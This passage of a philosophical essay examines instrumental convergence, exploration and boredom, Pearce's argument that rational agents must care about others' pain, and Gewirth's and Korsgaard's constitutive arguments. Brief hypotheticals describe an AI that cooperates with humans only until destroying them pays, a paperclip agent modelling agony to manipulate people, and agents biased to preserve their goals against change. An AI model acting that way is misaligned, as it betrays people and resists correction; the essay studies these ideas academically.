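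It is also unclear what it means for something to promote a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this. An evening of practice may raise the composer's chance of finishing her symphony compared with sleeping, but lower it compared with writing the last movement. Whether practice promotes her goal depends on the alternative it is compared with, and a list of useful things doesn't specify which alternative to use.

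### Drawing desires at random

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by asking what we could predict about an agent if we knew only that it was instrumentally rational. He calls the agent Sia. Her desires assign a number to each "world", meaning each way things could turn out for all she knows, and Gallow treats these numbers as random. He imposes three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, μ.
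- For each world, she is as likely to value it at μ + *x* or more as at μ − *x* or less.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

He then proves that in any one-off choice, Sia is as likely to prefer an act A to an act B as to prefer B to A, even if A would save her life or make her rich.

Biases appear only when she has more than two acts to choose from, or when her choices come in stages. To derive the first bias, Gallow adds the assumption that her value for each world follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to different worlds with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

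σ√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

For an act with a certain result, this equals σ. For an act that might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, it is σ√(4 × 1/16), or σ/2. An average of four unknown values is less likely to be extreme than a single one, so the uncertain act is less likely to be either the worst act available or the best. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The effect may be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

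She is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Her favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

The bias towards keeping her desires arises in a similar way. If Sia keeps her present desires, she will choose between *a* and *b*, but if she changes them, she will certainly take *a*. Gallow lets her care about whether she changed, so she might end up in one of three worlds: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, or *a* with her new ones. She will keep her desires if either of the first two is her favourite. If the values she assigns to the three worlds are independent and have the same distribution, the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3.

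Only this last bias corresponds to an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognition, technology or resources. More cognition may leave more to chance, since Sia can't tell what she will choose once she is cleverer. A bias towards having choices can also lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and she faces the same choice each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, because the safe option leaves her no further choices. So if her desires are random and she sticks to the plan she likes best, she will probably play.

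Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the item that Gallow recovers. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it *has*. This seems right about an agent that simply stops wanting something, but it does not seem to cover cases like Sia's. She chooses while she still has her old desires, so if she wants *b*, she has reason at that moment to avoid a change that would make her take *a*.

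Gallow's independence condition is also questionable. If we learn that Sia loves a world in which she finishes a symphony, we would normally expect her to love a world that differs only in the position of one grain of sand. Under Gallow's condition, we learn nothing about the second world from the first. But resources are usually thought to be useful because many worlds share something the agent wants, such as finished symphonies, and resources produce more of it. An agent whose values for worlds were unrelated would have much less use for resources.

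### What a larger set of options is worth

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops that condition. His random agent cares only about final outcomes. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about through some plan.

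Tarsney then distinguishes degrees of convergence. A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. For example, suppose an agent can either get *a* or keep the option of choosing between *a* and *b*. An agent that prefers *b* will keep the option, and one that prefers *a* is indifferent, so we can assume it tosses a coin. If a random agent is equally likely to prefer *a* or *b*, it keeps the option with probability ½ + ¼, or 75%. More generally, Tarsney proves that ranking one situation above another is strictly convergent if it offers everything the other does and something more. The ranking is absolutely convergent if the higher-ranked situation offers more in every direction, because the agent can then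 improve on whatever lottery it liked best before by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Tarsney uses these results to defend part of Bostrom's list. A dead agent can't do anything, and a living agent could produce roughly the same results by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as many possibilities. Free information can't remove any options, since the agent can always ignore it. He thinks the case for resources is weaker, because few resources help with every goal. The argument about survival is also idealised, because an agent's enemies might arm themselves against it while it lived and disarm once it was dead. Doing nothing would then have different results from dying.

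Gallow's 2/3 and Tarsney's 75% differ because the two models describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, *a* is the same outcome whether or not the agent had a choice. In Gallow's, getting *a* by choice and getting it without a choice are different worlds, and Sia may prefer the world without the choice. As with Maurice's holidays, distinctions like this can make any pattern of choice count as rational, and then no means is useful to every agent. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, which would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so the weaker results may still hold.

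Even in Tarsney's model, we can't always say which of two situations gives an agent more of what it needs. Suppose there are four outcomes, and in the first situation the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6. An easily pleased agent assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, so the first situation is worth 1 to it and the second 5/6. A hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, so the first is worth 1/3 to it and the second 1/2. Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open up others, so the extremes are easier to predict. Nearly every agent in the model would like the power to bring about any outcome at will, if it had to give up little enough to get it.

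Whatever its goals, an agent that cares only about outcomes and maximises expected utility never does worse by its own standards when it gains an option, provided that having the option has no drawbacks. Usefulness alone can't establish much more than this. Real options do have drawbacks. Gallow points out that a long menu takes time to read and may make other people resentful.

### Is boredom useful to everyone?

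An agent with limited knowledge has to divide its time between *exploiting* the best option it has found and *exploring* others that might be better. Yudkowsky accepts that every agent faces this trade-off, but he denies that every rational agent must therefore get bored. In his view, human boredom is only one way to explore, and the human wish for a steady supply of novelty is a final value that other agents could lack.

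A small calculation shows why. Suppose a known option pays 0.6 a round, in units of whatever the agent wants. There is a 30% chance that an untried option pays 1 every round and a 70% chance that it always pays 0. If there is only one round, trying it is a mistake, because its expected payoff is 0.3. But over N rounds, the agent can try it once and then stay with whichever option is better. It then expects

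0.3N + 0.7 × 0.6(N − 1) = 0.72N − 0.42

compared with 0.6N for never trying it. The trial is worthwhile if 0.12N is greater than 0.42, which means from four rounds on. Over 100 rounds, the agent expects 71.58 instead of 60.

After the trial, the agent knows exactly what both options yield, so it has no reason to explore again and will make the same choice for the next 99 rounds. Bostrom notes that information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision, and a second trial would provide only such information.

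A restless agent makes the same trial but then spends ten of the remaining rounds on the option it knows to be worse. In each of those rounds it loses 0.4 if the new option turned out well and 0.6 if it didn't, an average of 0.54. Its expected total is therefore 71.58 − 5.4 = 66.18. That is still well above 60, so selection could favour restlessness in animals that would otherwise never explore and can't do the calculation. But an agent that can do the calculation would give up the 5.4 only if it valued variety for its own sake.

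Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only paperclips. It would do a lot of research at first, do less as the discoveries became less useful, and then use its best method repeatedly. Aliens without our kind of boredom might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found. Human boredom is selective. People tire of playing the same level of a game, but not of breathing or of changing their beliefs when they get new evidence. The trade-off between exploring and exploiting doesn't require this particular pattern.

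The calculation assumes that the payoffs never change. Suppose that chance resets the second option every 50 rounds, with the same odds as before, and the agent knows when this happens. Trying that option once after each reset gives the agent 35.58 per 50 rounds instead of 30, so it should keep exploring for as long as the resets continue. If the resets came every three rounds, a trial would give it 1.74 per three rounds instead of 1.8, so it should never explore. Change can therefore make exploration permanently useful, unless it happens too quickly. An agent that can't tell when things have changed will often have reason to keep checking, but it would be checking the same option repeatedly, which a human might find as tedious as not exploring.

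Boredom may help humans achieve their other goals, but a motive can persist when it no longer serves its function, as sexual desire does. Someone who knew that she had already heard the best song she would ever hear, and that no other song would teach her anything useful, would probably still not want to hear only that one for the rest of her life. The function of boredom may be to signal that an activity has stopped serving a person's goals and that it is time to switch to another. Or boredom may work like simulated annealing, a search method in which a program sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck with one that is merely better than its neighbours. But annealing does not support a permanent wish for novelty, because such programs usually accept fewer and fewer worse solutions as the search goes on.

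She might answer that she wants new songs only because the old one gives her less pleasure each time. Then her reason for wanting variety depends on her pleasure fading, and a listener whose pleasure never faded would not have that reason. Humans also differ in this, since some people happily replay the same racing game thousands of times. The axioms allow an agent to rank repetitive sequences of experiences above varied ones.

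### When a means stops paying

The human and the alien both wanted the pass, but neither would have any reason to keep it once each had its favourite life for good. An agent likewise has no reason to keep anything it values only as a means once it has permanently secured its end. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and digests part of its own brain. The larva presumably doesn't plan this, but a rational agent that valued thinking only as a way to find a home might well do the same. A philosopher who values understanding for its own sake would still have a reason to pursue it after settling down.

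Two agents can therefore behave alike for years without sharing a final value. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of π and cooperates with humans for as long as this yields more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humans would yield more, it would immediately stop cooperating, although its final goal would be the same.

An agent can have reason to adopt a new final value because having it is useful. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to make deals with it unless it values promise-keeping as an end in itself. It might then have reason to give itself that value, and afterwards it would keep its promises even when breaking them would serve its other goals better. But this reason applies only to an agent that needs partners who can see its goals. An agent that doesn't need partners could remain indifferent to promises without making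 any mistake about means.

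## Whether understanding another's pain must move a rational agent

Nobody needs a further goal to want a toothache to stop, and it is hard to imagine a creature in agony that did not care about it. Avoiding pain is therefore a stronger candidate than sex for a value that all rational agents share. But even if every creature minds its own pain, a rational agent might not have to mind anyone else's. In his comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ* by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, Pearce argued that a rational agent must mind others' pain too. The comments appear with other posts of his in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014).

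### Jane and the cow

Jane, the guide's example of a rational diner, chooses a hamburger. Pearce points out that she would enjoy a veggie burger almost as much, while the cow has a very strong preference not to have its throat slit. Jane acts on the weaker preference because she can feel it and can't feel the cow's. Pearce thinks she has mistaken a limit on what she can feel for a fact about what matters. His argument, put in steps, is roughly this:

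1. An ideally rational agent knows all the relevant facts, including what experiences are like for those who have them.
2. To know fully what agony is like, an agent must represent it as it feels to the sufferer.
3. Agony is disturbing in itself, so an agent that represents it this way will want it to stop.
4. No sufferer has a special place in the world. If an agent cares more about one of two equally bad pains, it does so only because it has better access to that one.
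5. So an ideally rational agent weighs every preference it can affect by its strength, whoever has it.

Pearce's conclusion gives a cow more weight than a mosquito, because he thinks the cow's preferences are stronger. He does not rely on objective moral facts. He compares Jane's bias to the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Science does not support the impression each of us has of being at the centre of things, though natural selection favoured creatures that had it.

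Pearce also imagines two slave-owners who know that their slaves want freedom more than the owners want comfort. One frees her slaves, while the other keeps hers, reasoning that the slaves have no power to act on their preference. Pearce asks whether we would really call the second woman the ideally rational one, or just say that she exploits her power.

Masochists seem to be counterexamples to the third step, but Pearce replies that painful rituals make their brains release opioids, which feel good. He says they would no longer enjoy the pain if a drug blocked the opioids, and that nobody enjoys uncontrollable panic.

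### Modelling a motive without having it

Yudkowsky replied that an agent can understand a motive perfectly without sharing it. He described an agent that predicts how many paperclips each action would produce and takes the action with the highest expected number. If it needed to know how agony affects people, perhaps to manipulate them, it could work this out in any detail. But it would use the knowledge only to make predictions, and would still choose by the number of paperclips. To prove this agent impossible, one would have to show that it couldn't make the calculation, or that the result couldn't control its behaviour.

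He also suggested why people hold Pearce's view, which he said he had once held himself. When we feel happy, our minds represent the feeling as something to pursue. We can't tell by introspection that this reflects our own motivation, so desirability seems to be a property of happiness itself. When we then imagine another mind that understands happiness completely, we base it on our own reactions and assume that it would be moved too. The magazine artist who showed a giant insect desiring a woman made a similar mistake.

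This explains why people would find Pearce's view compelling even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Pearce could accept that happiness and motivation are closely connected and say that this is why nobody can fully understand happiness without feeling the motivation. He also accepts part of Yudkowsky's picture, granting that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and humans into paperclips without any insight into what it was doing to them. But he denies that such an agent would fully understand the world, and he thinks it would revise its goals if it ever discovered what agony is like.

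Another participant in the thread separated two questions this raises: whether a creature can feel pain without any aversion to it, and whether complete knowledge of pain requires feeling it. Pearce's argument fails if either a creature can feel pain and be indifferent to it, or an agent can know all about pain without feeling any.

### Pain without aversion

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has quite different causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes his pain, which turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. Some philosophers think such a state wouldn't be pain at all, so the example mainly shows what the dispute is about.

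Some patients come close. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described *pain asymbolia*, in which people with brain damage recognise pain but don't react to it normally. Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda reported six cases in *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988). The patients did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body and showed little or no distress. They seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves. All six had damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex.

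Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001), argued that such patients keep the sensory part of pain but lose its unpleasantness. If he is right, they don't refute Pearce's claim, which is about agony, because they don't feel agony. Colin Klein's interpretation in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015) is a bigger problem for Pearce's claim. The patients in the 1988 report also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no sensation in the body. Klein suggests that they have stopped caring about their bodies in general. Their pain might then be the same as ours, without the concern that normally makes it matter. This is hard to test, because a patient who says "that hurts" and smiles could fit either interpretation.

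Healthy people can also separate how strong a pain is from how unpleasant it is. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and his colleagues hypnotised volunteers, put their hands in painfully hot water, and suggested that the pain was more or less unpleasant than usual. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed a good deal, while their ratings of intensity hardly changed. But they did not report a terribly unpleasant pain that they had no wish to end, which is the case that would refute Pearce. If "unpleasant" means that the sufferer dislikes the feeling, no such case is possible. The third step would then be true by definition, and it would not apply to an agent that had the sensation without the dislike.

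There is better evidence of a separation for pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *liking* a reward from *wanting* it. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain will starve unless somebody feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths. In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats kept away from the lever. When the researchers then gave them drugs that create a craving for salt, the rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it, although they had never liked the taste of that water.

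Pearce himself mentioned research of this kind, writing that blocking dopamine and stimulating the brain's opioid "hotspots" can produce bliss without desire. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought an unmotivated mind couldn't be happy. But the example also counts against Pearce, because if a creature can be blissful and want nothing, then knowing exactly what bliss is like need not move anyone to produce more of it. Yudkowsky answered that heroin users may want nothing while the drug is working, but the thought of the bliss makes them want it again later. He doubted that a being with no capacity for desire or choice could be happy.

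These experiments don't settle the matter for pain, because they concern pleasure and a rat's face is only indirect evidence of what the rat feels. In addition, "wanting" in this research means a pull towards rewards and the cues that signal them, which is different from a considered preference. A person who felt no such pull might still choose bliss if asked.

### Knowledge without feeling

Even if whoever feels agony wants it to stop, Pearce's argument works only if an agent must feel agony to know about it. He compares pain with a bat's echolocation. A biologist could explain how bats navigate by sound and still not know what this is like for the bat, so an agent that has never felt pain would also be missing something. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether such an agent doesn't know a further fact or only lacks an experience.

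Even if Pearce is right about this, a person who had to feel pain to learn what it is like can still know it without feeling pain now. A woman who has had kidney stones knows what they are like and can think about them calmly. She may no longer have any strong motive to help a stranger who has them.

An agent that recreated the cow's agony in its own mind would want its own agony to stop, and the quickest way to do that would be to stop thinking about the cow. The philosopher Adrian Piper, discussing Thomas Nagel in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, notes that a vivid awareness of someone else's need can make people feel invaded, and that they may then suppress that awareness instead of helping.

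A stronger motive can also outweigh a weaker one. One commenter said that he minded the needle when he gave blood but accepted it for a good reason, and that an agent with both human feelings and a passion for paperclips might care a million times more about the paperclips. Pearce's argument requires the agent's concern to be as strong as the cow's preference, but fully understanding how bad agony feels doesn't obviously determine how much weight the agent should give it against everything else.

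Pearce's best evidence is *mirror-touch synaesthesia*, in which people who see someone being touched feel a touch on their own body. He thinks a psychopath who experienced other people's feelings in this way couldn't wantonly harm them, because it would be like harming himself. Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward found in 2007 that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia scored higher than others on a questionnaire about their emotional reactions to people. This fits Pearce's prediction, but a questionnaire that measures a tendency can't show that feeling another's pain must produce concern.

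Harma Meffert and her colleagues (2013) found contrary evidence when they scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders watching films of hands touching or hurting each other. During the films, they saw less activity than in other people in the regions that were active when the men had such experiences themselves. But when the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. If this activity reflects shared feeling, the men could share it but usually didn't. Pearce could reply that they shared the feeling only faintly, as all humans do.

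Pearce's remaining claim is that favouring oneself is an error. Jane can accept that her feelings have no special place in the universe and still care about them more than the cow's, so she need not have a false belief, unlike someone who thinks the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Pearce therefore needs a reason to think that caring more is irrational in itself, and his most persuasive one concerns a pension.

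### Jill and her pension

Pearce imagines a young woman, Jill, who is tempted to empty her retirement savings. As a pensioner, she will strongly prefer not to be destitute, but she can't feel that preference now, any more than she can feel a slave's or a cow's. Most people would say she should take it into account anyway. If a preference can count even though she can't feel it, she needs some other reason for ignoring the cow's.

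This argument is older than Pearce. In the last edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), Sidgwick notes that people demand a proof that they should care about everyone's happiness, but not that they should care about their own. He thinks that if it is fair to ask why people should give up their own happiness for someone else's, it is also fair to ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. The question is especially awkward for followers of Hume, who held that the self is only a series of connected experiences. Sidgwick asks why, on that view, one part of the series should care about another part any more than about a different series.

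A prudent egoist cares equally about every time in her own life but favours herself over other people. Parfit later argued in *Reasons and Persons* that this position can be attacked from two sides. A moralist will ask why it should matter whose pain it is if it doesn't matter when it happens, and someone who cares only about the present will ask why the future should matter if other people don't. An egoist can answer that Pensioner Jill is the same person as young Jill, so she benefits from her own sacrifice, whereas Jane gets nothing in return for giving up her burger. Sidgwick treats the distinction between individuals as real and fundamental.

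One can also resist the argument by denying that reason requires prudence. The thin theory allows an agent to give no weight to some of its own future pain, as the example of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays shows. Hume said that preferring one's own lesser good is not contrary to reason. If young Jill cares only about this week, she can admit that Pensioner Jill and the cow are in the same position and ignore them both. The comparison therefore challenges only those who think she must save.

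Sidgwick held that no argument will move an egoist who says only that his own happiness is *his* ultimate end, because nobody can prove that the difference between his happiness and another person's is not all-important for him. One can only point out that kindness will benefit him, or appeal to his sympathies. But if he says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, then he has to admit that anyone else's equal happiness is just as good. G. E. Moore objected that nothing could be a rational end for one person and not for another, since whatever is truly good is good for everyone to pursue. An egoist can avoid this objection by not calling his happiness good in that sense. He can say instead that each person has reason to pursue his own happiness, a principle that applies to everyone but requires nobody to help others.

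### Nagel's argument from resentment

Nagel tried to show that even this position is unstable. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argues first that if you will have a reason to speak Italian when you are in Rome in six weeks, you have a reason to learn some now. To deny it, he thinks, is to fail to see the present as one time among others that are equally real. He then argues that a person who ignores other people's reasons makes a similar mistake about persons. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the central idea, which goes like this:

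1. You are tormenting a stranger, and someone asks how you would like it if a stranger did that to you.
2. You would dislike it, and you would also resent it. To resent it is to think that your tormentor has a reason to stop.
3. That reason is simply that you don't like what he is doing.
4. To your tormentor you are just somebody or other. So if your dislike gives him a reason, it does so because it is a person's dislike and not because it is yours.
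5. The stranger you are tormenting dislikes it too, so you have a reason to stop.

If I judge that I have reason to take an aspirin, that judgment can move me to take one. I can also judge impersonally that a certain person with a headache has reason to take an aspirin. Nagel thought that if I really see myself as one person among others, the impersonal judgment must also be able to move me, even before I consider which person I am. And if it can move me whoever the person is, other people's headaches give me reasons too.

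An egoist can object at the second step. He can dislike being tormented and try to prevent it without thinking that his tormentor has any reason to stop. A chess player takes a similar attitude. She can see that her opponent has good reason to take her queen, yet she has no reason to help him and doesn't resent it when he does. She can also see the game from outside. If she were watching two strangers play, she could judge that White has reason to take the queen without caring whether White does, and the judgment would move her only if she were playing White.

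Nagel later accepted a very similar point. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures he gave in 1979, he distinguishes *agent-neutral* reasons, such as a reason for anyone to reduce the amount of misery in the world, from *agent-relative* reasons, such as a reason for each person to pursue his own interest. He says both kinds are objective because we can understand both from outside. But accepting an agent-relative reason commits someone to wanting something only once he works out what it implies for himself. So the egoist can regard himself as one person among others after all.

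Critics have also attacked Nagel's claim that some desires merely accompany the reasons that really motivate us, which he used to argue that another's interest can motivate me without my already having a desire to help. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, calls Nagel's brief argument for this claim bad and its influence undeserved. The fact that we can always say that someone who helps wanted to help doesn't show that the desire played no part in motivating them. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* (2005), concludes that any argument of this kind must fail.

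Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't establish what Pearce wants. Nagel said in a postscript that the argument showed only that each personal reason has an impersonal counterpart, and he allowed that the personal reason may keep some force of its own. Jane might then have a reason to spare the cow and a stronger reason to eat it. Nagel came to think that some personal reasons have no impersonal counterpart. Korsgaard reports that he held that a man's desire to climb Kilimanjaro gives him a reason to climb it but nobody else a reason to help.

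Nagel made an exception for pain. In the lectures, he argues that if pain mattered only to the sufferer, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be no reason for me to *have* one. He finds this very peculiar. An egoist may not, because he never thought there were reasons of the second kind. Nagel admits that the badness of pain seems self-evident to him, so he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it. He also says that denying it would be unreasonable but not inconsistent, and that Hume's man who would destroy the world to save his finger is unreasonable in the same way. Nagel is using the thick sense of rationality here, since the thin theory would allow both the denial and the man's preference.

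Korsgaard questions whether Nagel should say that suffering is bad in itself. She suggests that it can be bad for everyone *because* it is bad for the sufferer, if people come to share one another's ends. But she points out that values arising from relations between people needn't extend to everyone, since friendships and marriages create values of their own. An alien that had no relations with us would need a further reason to share our concern. It is also uncertain whether Jane must respond to the cow's pain. Nagel held that a creature that can't think about what it should do has no reasons, so if Jane must respond only to the reasons of others, the cow may have none for her to respond to. If she must respond to the badness of pain itself, it makes no difference that the cow can't reason.

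### Agents that cannot feel pain

Pearce's argument that every fully rational agent would care about others' pain depends on three conditions. Full rationality must require knowing what pain is like, knowing this must require feeling pain, and feeling pain must guarantee an aversion to it wherever it occurs. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Feeling agony could at most guarantee an aversion to one's own agony. Extending that aversion to others' pain requires a further premise, that it is irrational to care whose pain it is.

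If an agent can't feel pain, it is doubtful whether it meets the other conditions either. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied twelve people born unable to feel pain. These people judged pain from faces about as well as anyone else. When they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, they rated the pain lower and felt less aversion than other people did. Those with more empathy gave higher ratings. So people can recognise pain and care about it without ever having felt it. But these people had felt other kinds of distress, such as grief and fear, which may have helped them understand what they saw.

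An agent that had never felt anything unpleasant would have nothing similar to rely on. Pearce would say it is ignorant of an important feature of the world and should give itself the capacity to feel pain. But in the thin sense, an agent has reason to learn something only if the knowledge serves its ends. If feeling agony would make the agent revise its goals, as Pearce predicts, its present goals would usually give it reason not to acquire that capacity.

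Nagel's early argument doesn't require the agent to feel pain, since someone can interfere with any of its ends. If the agent thinks its own frustration gives others a reason to stop interfering, it would have to accept that the cow's frustration gives it a reason too. But it might regard interference only as something to predict and prevent, and then it would have no such thought to generalise. On Nagel's later view, the cow's agony would give even this agent a reason to act. The agent might never recognise that reason, and could ignore it without being inconsistent or making a mistaken prediction.

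## Whether being an agent commits one to any values

An agent that cannot feel pain and ignores the cow's agony is still trying to achieve something. *Constitutive arguments* start from that fact alone. They claim that anyone who acts is committed to certain values, because valuing those things is part of being an agent. Someone who moves chess pieces into a pretty pattern and doesn't care about checkmate isn't playing chess at all. If agency is like this, there may be aims that anyone who acts must have.

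A successful argument of this kind would pass the test for a shared value, because it assumes that an agent has ends without assuming which ones. The American philosophers Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard made the best-known attempts. Both tried to show that an agent's concern with her own ends commits her to a concern for everybody.

### Gewirth: from purposes to rights

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, each step is a claim that an agent must accept from her own point of view:

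1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people should not interfere with them. To hold this is to claim a right to them.
5. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that all agents have this right.

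Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice, which violence, deception or addiction can prevent. Well-being has three levels. The first includes life, health and food. The second covers the conditions for keeping one's abilities undiminished, such as not being robbed, and the third covers the means of extending them, such as education, self-esteem and wealth. The right that Gewirth derives requires agents not to interfere with others' freedom and well-being, and also to help others obtain these goods, at least when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves.

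He claims that every rational agent must accept that they have this right, or contradict themselves. He doesn't claim to have shown directly that they have it. Beyleveld, a legal philosopher who defends the argument, says that agents who think they may violate the resulting principle contradict the claim that they are agents.

The opening step assumes very little, because regarding an action as "good" here means only regarding it as worth doing. A burglar regards his burglary as worth carrying out, and a glutton may regard a third dessert as worth eating although he knows it is bad for him.

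The claim that every agent needs freedom and well-being has exceptions, as does Bostrom's list of useful means. Someone who wants to kill himself needs to stay alive only until he does it. It is also unclear why an agent should care what agents need in general, rather than what she needs for her own purposes. A novelist, for example, may need a quiet room much more than wealth. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) answers that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general. That is reasonable advice for people who expect their purposes to change, but an agent with a single fixed purpose could ignore it.

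The most disputed step goes from needing something to having a right to it. Gewirth supports it with an indirect proof, which Pomona College's course handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) lays out line by line. Suppose I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then they may interfere, so it is permissible for me to lack both. But I have already said that I must have them, so I have contradicted myself.

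The contradiction depends on an ambiguity in "must". When a general says he must keep his supply lines open, he means only that he can't win the war without them. Like the chess player in the reply to Nagel, he need not think the enemy *ought* to hold back. He isn't giving the enemy permission either, because he may not think of himself as making rules for the enemy. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

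Gewirth explained in a later reply that the rights are at first only *prudential*, because the agent bases them on what he needs for his own purposes, and that they become moral when he extends them to everyone. But the difficulty remains. If "others should not interfere with me" means only that my purposes require them not to, then consistency makes me accept that your purposes require me not to interfere with you. I can accept that and interfere anyway, just as a general can know that the enemy needs supply lines and still attack them. If it means that others have a *reason* to leave me alone, then consistency does give me a reason to leave you alone, but my need for freedom doesn't show that others have such a reason.

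Gewirth has a good reply to one objection to the final step. Someone might claim rights on the ground that she is exceptionally intelligent, and not merely that she is an agent. But if she lost that intelligence, she would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so by his argument she would still have to claim the right. Being an agent is therefore a sufficient ground for the claim. This may persuade people who claim rights for themselves that they should grant them to others, but it doesn't apply to an agent who, like the general, claims none.

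### Korsgaard: from reasons to humanity

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures that she published as a book in 1996, begins with reflection instead of need. On her account, the other animals act on their desires without making those desires objects of attention. A person who feels an urge to do something can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason, and as long as she is asking, she can't go ahead without an answer. The argument, in outline, is this:

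1. A reflective agent can't act on a desire unless she endorses it as a reason.
2. To decide which desires to endorse, she needs a principle, and she sees the principle as expressing who she is. Korsgaard calls this conception of herself a *practical identity*. It is a description under which she values herself, such as "friend", "mother" or "Christian".
3. She could give up any particular identity, but not all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything.
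4. She needs an identity because she is a reflective agent, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her *humanity*. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her humanity.
5. Reasons are not private to the person who has them. So other people's humanity gives her reasons, as her own does.

Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to reflect on one's desires, so an alien that did this would have it too. But an agent could satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and plan brilliantly without asking whether its desires were reasons to act. It would be rational according to the thin theory, but Korsgaard's argument wouldn't apply to it. So the argument can at most show what all *reflective* agents must value.

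Korsgaard admits that after the first two steps her system still contains "an element of relativism". She thinks any reflective agent must meet Kant's requirement to act only on principles they could will as laws. But she distinguishes this from the *moral law*, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. In an example she takes from Plato, someone who refuses to return a weapon because its owner has gone mad and may hurt somebody acts on a good principle. Someone who refuses because he wants the weapon for himself does not, even though he does the same thing. A principle is good if the act and its purpose fit together in a way the agent could will as a law. But a law can cover more or fewer people. An egoist's law covers only the interests of her own life, and keeping the weapon may suit it well. Even someone who acts on every passing desire has a law,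 which is that the desire of the moment is a reason.

In a commentary published with the lectures, G. A. Cohen imagined an idealised Mafioso who holds himself to a strict code of strength and honour and would despise himself if he went soft. Korsgaard accepted that he has a real obligation to keep to his code. She added that if he kept asking why the code matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does, and would then have to give up being a Mafioso. Her case against him therefore depends on the last two steps of her argument.

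Needing one's reflective nature in order to have reasons is not obviously the same as valuing it. As Kerstein (2001) explains, Korsgaard thinks that the only alternative to valuing humanity is complete practical scepticism, the view that we have no reason to do anything. In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard suggests that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express a value we necessarily place on ourselves. But suppose a woman concludes that she would be happier as an animal that never asked for reasons, and takes a pill that will make her one. She needed her capacity for reflection to reach this decision, but she valued it only as a means. Korsgaard could reply that by trusting her reflection, the woman treated it as an authority. That may be true, but people can trust something, such as a map, without valuing it once it has served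 its purpose.

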